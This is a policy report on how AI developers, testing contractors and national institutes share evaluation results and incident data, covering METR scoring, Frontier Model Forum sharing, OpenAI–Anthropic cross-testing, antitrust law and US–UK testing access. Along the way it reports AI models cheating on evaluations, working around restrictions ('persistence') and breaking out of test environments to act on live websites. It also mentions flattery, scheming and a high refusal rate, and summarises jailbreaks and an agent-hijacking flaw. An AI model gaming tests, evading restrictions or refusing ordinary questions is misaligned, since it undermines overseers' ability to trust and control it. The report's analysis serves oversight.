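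A common format also can't recover data on events that nobody recorded. A developer that kept only the files California's law requires would have nothing to share about the visa applications.

### Why two test scores may not measure the same thing

Evaluation results are usually numbers, but each score describes a model under particular test conditions. Changing those conditions can change the score as much as changing the model can, so results can be harder to compare than they look.

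- **Model version.** Developers update models without always changing the name, and may test an early version that differs from the one they release. The company hosting a model may also store its parameters with fewer digits to save money, which can alter its answers.
- **Safeguards.** A model that refuses to answer questions about weapons scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge. That result describes its safeguards. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do if someone removed them has to test a version without them.
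- **Tools.** An agent with a web browser, a working code environment and a way to keep notes can finish tasks that the same model would fail with text alone. A bug in one of those tools can look like a lack of ability.
- **Effort.** Evaluators choose how long a model can reason and how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. One evaluator could report 20% and another 89% for the same model on the same task.
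- **Scoring rules.** Evaluators have to decide what counts as success, including whether to give credit for partial answers and what to do when a model cheats.

METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated.

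An evaluator can score a cheating run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Scoring it as a failure always gives the lowest figure and counting it as a success the highest, which here is at least 24 times the lowest. The gap can be this large because the test has few very long tasks, so changing the results on a handful of them shifts the curve a lot. METR has also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are better read as signs that the model was beyond the test's range than as measurements.

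Which of these scoring rules is best depends on how the result will be used. A company deciding whether to trust the model with a week of unsupervised work should count cheating as failure, because it wants the work done properly. A national institute worried about dangerous abilities should be less reassured by the resulting low figure, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. An institute that received only the figures "11.3 hours" from one evaluator and "270 hours" from another could easily conclude that they had tested different models. If it also received a record of every run, with cheating marked, it could recalculate the score under its own rule.

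### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

National institutes have tested models together through an international network to find out how far their results agree. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented information when it should have relied on a text it was given. Llama is an open-weight model, so the teams could run it themselves. Even so, they found that small differences in method, and the techniques used to make a model run more efficiently, could significantly affect the results.

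Singapore led a second exercise testing two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test how the models handled privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around their safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and human speakers of each language checked them. The models' safety behaviour varied between languages, and the AI judge and the humans sometimes disagreed.

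That design makes differences between languages hard to interpret. If a model looked less safe in Telugu than in French, the cause could be the model, the translation, how accurately the AI judge scores Telugu answers, or stricter human reviewers on one team. Having two teams score some of the same answers would help show whether reviewer strictness was the cause, but only if both teams had people who spoke the language.

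The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. The teams tested both open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They said they mainly wanted to understand methodological problems, not compare the models. This was sensible because an agent may take dozens of steps, and a different time limit or a tool that breaks early can change the rest of the run. As a result, after three exercises the network had learned more about how to run tests together than about which models were dangerous.

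In February 2026 the network announced that it had agreed on several principles for evaluating models. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) lists reproducibility, transparency and the objective of an evaluation among the areas of agreement. The institutes, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, left open what information they should share and how evaluation should extend from models to whole AI systems.

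Comparability depends on both open questions. A system includes the tools, instructions and safeguards around a model. The visa applications happened because of how a model responded to a broken page in a test with live internet access, and a test of the model's knowledge alone would not have revealed the problem. Sharing matters because another team can't reproduce a result without knowing most of the test conditions, but developers and institutes want to keep some of those conditions secret. The institutes could therefore agree that results should be reproducible and still be unable to reproduce each other's.

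### What a common list did for software flaws

Computer security had a similar problem in the 1990s. Companies that sold tools for finding software flaws each used their own names for the flaws, so a customer with two tools couldn't easily tell whether the tools had found the same flaw or two different ones. In 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, proposed a common list. The list began that September with 321 entries and is now called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

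A CVE record is short. It contains an identifier made up of a year and a number, a description of the flaw, the affected products and versions, the type of weakness, at least one public reference, and the name of the organisation that assigned the identifier. Hundreds of organisations can assign identifiers, including software companies, security firms and national response teams, each for an agreed set of products. MITRE and CISA, which funds the programme, cover products that no other organisation covers.

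The programme also has a counting rule, which generally gives two flaws separate identifiers if developers can fix one without fixing the other. This rule wouldn't settle every argument about AI incidents, but it would have helped with the Irregular case. If a single change to the test environment would have prevented all the break-ins, the fault would have had one identifier, which every developer's incident report could refer to. Whoever assigned the identifiers would first have had to establish how many scenarios were faulty, because Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts differ on this.

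With shared identifiers, a researcher's warning, a company's repair and a customer's scanning tool can all refer to the same flaw. Other organisations have built on the list without having to agree on everything else. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and technical details. Since 2021, CISA has kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must fix those flaws by set dates.

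The list has also had serious problems. In early 2024 NIST fell behind in adding details to new records, leaving thousands of flaws with an identifier but no official severity score. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract was about to run out. CISA extended the contract about a day before funding would have ended for a format the whole industry relied on.

Software companies often assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their own products. They know the products best, but they also have an interest in the outcome, and a company can be slow to accept that a bug is a security flaw. By contrast, the team behind Linux, the open-source operating system, has given an identifier to almost any bug fix that might affect security since it gained the power to assign them in 2024, which has produced thousands of records. A product with many CVE records may therefore have more flaws than its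 rivals, or its assigner may just be more inclusive. AI developers that numbered their own incidents would have the same discretion, and a public count would give them a reason to record fewer.

The CVE format would suit faults in test environments and safeguards better than faults in model behavior. A software flaw usually has a known location, and a repair either removes it or doesn't. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic attributed most of its October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely, but that may not eliminate it. It's also unclear how to establish that two developers' models have the same flaw, or that a new version of one model no longer has it.

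## Data-sharing agreements between developers

Developers can find out whether their models share a flaw by telling each other what they find or by testing each other's models. The largest American developers have tried both.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all of its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling the scope and the legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information:

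- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
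- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

None of these categories explicitly includes incidents or near misses, and the July break-ins fit them only partly. A member could have reported, as a capability of concern, that a model kept attacking a real target. But the most useful warning for other developers was about Irregular's test machines, not a flaw in any model. The published scope doesn't clearly cover that warning, though a member could still have shared it.

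Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security. These include building evaluations, fixing their own systems, planning for incidents and generating training data to close a known safety gap. A company may not use a rival's information simply to make its own model more capable. That rule would be hard to enforce, because engineers who learn what a rival's model can do will still know it when they return to ordinary product work.

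The Forum has published little about how the exchange works. It says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It doesn't explain how a company submits an item, whether every member receives it, or whether recipients learn who sent it. These details affect how willing a company is to report an embarrassing failure. The one procedure the Forum has described predates the agreement. The Forum notified researchers at other members about jailbreaks that Anthropic had written up for publication and about OpenAI's threat reports. The two companies had little to lose by sharing this material, since they were already making it public.

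There are no public figures on how much the agreement is used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop resources on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across its members. It has not said how many items members shared, how many came from each company, how long they took to arrive or what any recipient changed. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, but no count of exchanges.

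All the evidence that the agreement works comes from the Forum, which runs it, and nobody outside can check that evidence. The Forum could publish the number of items in each category and the typical delay between discovery and sharing without revealing anything an attacker could use.

Many organisations with relevant information aren't part of the agreement. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, isn't a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. The Forum restricts membership to companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. A testing contractor such as Irregular can't meet the first condition, though it may see faults that affect several members. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and was also exploring ways to share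 with governments.

Developers seem readier to cooperate against a common adversary than to report their own failures. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from copying their models. Copying usually involves distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation threatens the companies' revenue as well as safety, so their success in stopping it would be weak evidence that a developer would tell its rivals it had lost control of an agent.

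### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and published the results in August. Each company gave the other access through its API, the interface software uses to query a model, and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

| Tester | Models tested | What it tested | Main findings |
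|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Handling of conflicting instructions, resistance to jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming | Claude handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions it made few errors but declined to answer up to 70% of the time. |
| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Flattery of users, help with misuse, self-preservation, whistleblowing, undermining of oversight | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. |

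Mint summarized the exercise as showing that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers and OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous queries. This summary leaves out that OpenAI's two reasoning models did much better on misuse than its two general-purpose models.

The exercise subjected each company's models to tests that its own staff hadn't designed, so it could reveal problems they hadn't thought to look for. But the two companies tested for different things, so the results can't be used to rank one against the other. Each company also knew that its rival was about to publish a report on it, which may have made both less critical. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could lead to a fix but couldn't delay a release.

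In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed that the companies had discussed making such tests legally binding. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. Accounts of what happened next conflict:

- SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of the report, says that the companies and their lawyers were completing the agreement earlier in 2026. A person familiar with the talks didn't know whether they finished before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Both companies declined to comment.
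- Mint described the negotiations as continuing in September, as did Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) in late October.
- Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a podcast's summary of the reporting, according to which the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

The word "neared" in the original headline and the timing in the Korean account suggest, but don't prove, that the talks had stalled. Neither company has announced a signed agreement, and there is no public evidence that one is in force.

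The agreement excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary. That would have left a large gap even if the companies had signed it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model, which Anthropic couldn't have tested under the proposed terms. Musk suggested in September that rivals should test each other's models before release, which would narrow the gap but require companies to show competitors their unfinished products.

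Distillation is one of two reasons Ehsan gives why a company's lawyers might object to cross-testing. A rival that can query a model at length can also collect its outputs for training. The promise not to keep data is presumably meant to prevent this, but depending on how the contract defines "data", it might also stop testers from keeping the transcripts they would need to prove a finding or check a later fix.

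The other reason is liability. If a developer released a model despite a rival's written warning, the warning would be useful evidence against it. Musk said the liability in that case would be "enormous". This benefits the public, because it gives the developer a reason to act on the warning. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because a company can avoid creating such records by staying out. The 2025 exercise shows that companies will sometimes accept this risk, at least for models they have already released.

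### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs its harms and benefits to competition. Information exchanges usually fall under the rule of reason, so their legality depends heavily on what the companies exchange and what they do with it.

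Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that sharing threat indicators, specific vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of similar cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns. Discussing release dates, investment in training or the pace of development is riskier because it can help rivals coordinate what they sell and when.

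Mondaq also counts discussions of model capabilities among the riskier exchanges, which complicates the Forum's third category. If two developers tell each other what their unreleased models can do, they may learn about each other's product plans as well as a danger. The Forum says its arrangements comply with competition law, but in June Meserole still asked for clear guidance on what companies may share.

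The agencies have had no general guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew their 2000 guidelines, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the work as still under way in July.

The dispute became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The two statements are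 compatible if Lehane meant conversations about risks and Amodei also meant an agreement about pace. Companies can warn each other about jailbreaks without delaying products, but a joint slowdown deliberately restricts output.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on the same day as Lehane that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He was giving a personal opinion, and he worried that the combination would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar objection.

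The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. By October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

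The White House encouraged rival AI developers to meet. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a 29 September accord whose signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The accord is voluntary, and a president's approval does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Courts may find such a letter persuasive, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about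 needing a waiver. The suit concerns the pace of AI development, not the exchange of safety data, but it gives lawyers a reason to be cautious about any meeting between the same companies.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures, and ventures that notify the government are liable for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. An exchange of incident reports with no joint research project might not qualify.

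In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quoted a panel of unnamed competition experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested using a standard-setting organisation, which is roughly what the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. If courts apply that reasoning to AI, developers can't defend a joint slowdown merely by arguing that competition is dangerous.

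Developers therefore have good reason under competition law to be careful about joint decisions on releases. But the law does little to explain silence about a failure like Irregular's, because a warning that test machines can reach the internet contains nothing about prices, customers or product plans. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, has said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

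### The record in cybersecurity

ISACs, the centres where companies exchange news of attacks, have existed since the late 1990s. Each serves one sector, such as banking, electricity or health care. When a member sees an attack, it sends the centre a report. The centre's analysts check the report, remove the member's name if it wants anonymity, add what they know from other reports and send an alert to the other members. Many centres give each alert a label that shows who may receive it. Red alerts are restricted to named recipients, amber alerts to people in the recipient's organisation or its clients who need them, and green alerts to the wider security community. Alerts labelled "clear" can go to anyone.

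An ISAC adds analysts who work for the whole sector. A bank that receives an alert can learn whether other banks have seen the same attack without learning which ones. The Forum may do something similar, but its public descriptions don't mention anonymity or explain how much analysis its staff do.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave this kind of exchange legal protection. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical information that describes an attack or a security weakness, and "defensive measures" against them. Companies that follow its rules, including removing irrelevant personal information, receive several protections:

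- Nobody can sue them for sharing the information.
- Exchanging it with other companies for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law.
- The government must keep what they submit out of public-records requests, and generally can't use it to take enforcement action over their lawful activities.
- Sharing with the government does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing information, but customers can still sue a company over the breach itself. The Act's antitrust exemption also complicates the argument that agency guidance is enough to let competitors share information. Congress passed the exemption 20 months after the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published their April 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Some AI information would plausibly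 fit the Act's definitions, such as a technique for stealing a model or perhaps a jailbreak. A report that a model filed visa applications without being told to probably wouldn't fit, because no attacker was involved.

Companies also can't count on the Act staying in force. Congress enacted it for ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few weeks, then extended it to 30 September 2026. These short renewals give a general counsel good reason to hesitate before joining a permanent sharing scheme.

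Legal protection hasn't guaranteed participation either. The Act led to Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its participants automatically exchange threat indicators. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that participation and the number of shared indicators had fallen steeply since 2020. Much of the drop in indicators occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about moving data into the system. The inspector general also criticized CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

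The Forum could be more exposed to the loss of a single contributor because it has only six members. If one stopped sending reports, the others could lose a large part of what they receive, and without published figures outsiders wouldn't notice. Unlike an automated feed, the Forum lets its members discuss findings. This is an advantage because a new way to defeat a model's safeguards usually needs explanation, whereas a machine can use a network address linked to an attacker without any.

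In July 2025 the US government's AI action plan called for an AI-ISAC, a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It doesn't appear to have opened. When Meserole described the available channels to Congress in June 2026, he mentioned the existing ISACs, the developers' direct links with government and the Forum's agreement, but not an AI-ISAC. He advised lawmakers to strengthen those channels before creating new ones, which would also preserve the Forum's role. Existing ISACs have members the Forum lacks, including banks, hospitals and utilities whose systems a stray agent might enter, so they could warn potential victims as well as other developers.

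## Agreements with and between national institutes

A developer may find it easier to share information with a national institute than with a rival, because the institute has no product that the information could improve. Developers now give institutes a good deal of access before releasing a model. Institutes share much less with each other, and the American institute stopped publishing its findings in June 2026.

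### How a testing agreement works

The US institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would get each company's major new models before and after release and work with the companies to measure and reduce risks. The agreements are memoranda of understanding and are not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

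In May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The article says the agreements cover every major American lab, though Meta isn't among the five companies it names.

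A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to a model, usually through the developer's own servers so that the model's parameters never leave the company. An institute that receives a model a week before launch can only run tests it already has, because it can't build a good new one in that time. The UK institute's hardest cyber test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

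Developers often give the institute a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. To find out whether the safeguards work, the institute has to test the version that customers will use.

The institute often needs help to judge a model's answers, since few of its staff could tell whether advice on a nuclear device was correct. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.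 They develop tests together and give feedback on models, so a developer's model can reach much of the government through one agreement with the institute.

The May agreements also allow tests in classified settings. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the security agencies a larger role. Agencies must create a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Developers can choose to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out any mandatory licence, and agencies share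 their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The agreements have the clearest results when institutes tell developers what they found in testing. According to OpenAI, the US institute found two security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. According to an opinion article from CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5's protections against helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. Its author, a Google-sponsored policy fellow, doesn't say who checked the fixes.

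These findings went back to the company whose model had the flaw. It is unclear from NIST's public summaries whether the institute may warn a second developer whose model might share it. An institute with five agreements could try the same attack on all five companies' models and report each model's results only to the company that developed it. This would avoid much of the difficulty caused by rivalry between developers, but the institute would need time to repeat the work and a current model from each company.

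### What the institutes publish

The UK institute publishes many of its results. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations the same day to review their risk assessments.

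The institute also published a long list of limits on the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and it had turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work in the simulation. It also admitted that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected machines without breaking into the outer ones first. Readers can therefore see why they should discount the result, and other testers know to check their own routers. The commercial testing contractor in the July incidents disclosed much less about its faulty environment.

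The American institute used to publish model assessments too. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop while the government implemented the executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that White House officials told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements. The institute kept testing internally. In November the Associated Press reported that it still wasn't publishing its research, although it had joined the NSA and CISA in putting its name to the October practices for handling incidents.

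Some of this information is worth withholding, particularly attack methods and findings about unreleased models. But the UK institute has shown that a government can publish a model's score, the test conditions and the main caveats without revealing the attack methods. If a government doesn't publish at least that much, a hospital or a foreign institute has to rely on the developer's own account.

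### Tests that neither side can show the other

A developer wants to keep its model's parameters secret, and an institute may want to keep its test questions secret, particularly if they draw on classified intelligence. If the institute sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them. If the institute runs the model on its own computers, the model could leak to a competitor or a hostile state. Contracts can forbid recording the questions or disclosing the model, but neither side can easily check that the other is complying.

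A secure enclave could reduce how much the developer and the institute need to trust each other. It is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program runs, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The two sides agree on the test program in advance. The chip produces a signed record of which program it has loaded, and each side checks that record before releasing the key to its own data. The program runs the questions on the model inside the enclave and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

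OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute. The pilot used a small public model and public questions instead of secret ones. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave and let outsiders verify the result. These projects showed that the procedure works, but not that an institute could run a classified test on a frontier model this way. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, and all of them would need protection.

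Security is one obstacle. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves using equipment costing less than $1,000, and could use those keys to undermine the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. The side hosting the machine would have that access, so the other side would still need to trust the host or post a guard.

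If an enclave releases only a score, the institute also misses information it needs. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how METR treated cheating, which no one could have learned from the score alone. Releasing the transcripts would provide that information but would also show the developer the questions. Enclaves therefore suit fixed questions with clear answers better than tests of agents, whose results a human often has to interpret.

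An agency can sometimes turn secret knowledge into a form it can share. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology was dangerous, written so that staff without clearance could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter and said in 2025 that it was 96% accurate in early tests on artificial conversations. The agency didn't have to reveal a classified test, and the list was more useful to Anthropic than a test score would have been. This works only where the agency can describe the danger without explaining how to create it.

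### Who the American institute answers to

Developers show an institute their unreleased models partly because they expect it to judge the models on technical grounds. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by La Nación, raised doubts about whether CAISSI could still do so. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, although the institute belongs to the Commerce Department. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this.

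A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. This report and the later one may well describe the same arrangement.

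Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen. Findings might more quickly reach someone who can act on them, but be less likely to reach anyone else. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a test result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing because the assessments are unpublished.

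CAISI has also had unstable leadership. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was removed as director after four days in April, reportedly because officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. When Burns was removed, Anthropic was in court with the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, while giving another part of the government access to its unreleased models. The company might be more reluctant to share those models if the same officials controlled both parts.

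The Associated Press puts CAISSI's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the UK institute's. In the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the policy researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin give $15 million for CAISSI and nearly $90 million for the UK institute. On either estimate, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less than the UK on testing their models. Computing power is probably not the main expense in tests like Zero Energy, where a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 but building the network took five months of specialists' time. An underfunded institute will tend to reuse old tests, which may be too easy for a new model.

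### What the international network exchanges

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The network can't require members to share anything or developers to submit models.

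Thurnherr records that the members committed to share research findings, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools, all "as appropriate". In practice they have mostly exchanged methods, through joint tests of already public models and through software such as Inspect, the UK institute's free testing platform. If the institutes agree on how to test, a developer doesn't have to satisfy ten different sets of demands and has less reason to move to the country with the weakest. Thurnherr also warns that once many institutes adopt a shared method, it becomes harder to correct.

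The network doesn't give its members access to the unreleased models that other members can test. An institute that gets a model under a confidential agreement generally needs the developer's permission to share the model or its findings. A member such as Kenya, which has no frontier developer to negotiate with, therefore learns about most new models when the public does.

The American and British institutes have cooperated more closely with each other than with the whole network. In April 2024 their governments agreed to work together on testing. Later that year the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, gave the companies their findings and published the results. The developers had consented, the group was small, and both governments already exchanged intelligence, conditions that are hard to reproduce among the network's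 ten members.

### Who gets to test first

The partnership between the American and British institutes came under strain in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

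A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before allies received the models, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". Under the June executive order, the government similarly gets a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The September request may have applied that rule to an ally, though the White House has not explained it that way.

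It is unclear how much difference the White House request made. The UK institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter earlier that month. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to the White House request. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations, which doesn't show whether it withheld the model at the government's request or by its own choice.

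The American position has some logic, because a model that can find flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government has reason to repair its own systems before more people get access. But much of that software runs in Britain too, and British agencies could be repairing it at the same time. The delay would also leave the UK institute with less of the short period before release, when a developer can still fix a problem before it reaches customers.

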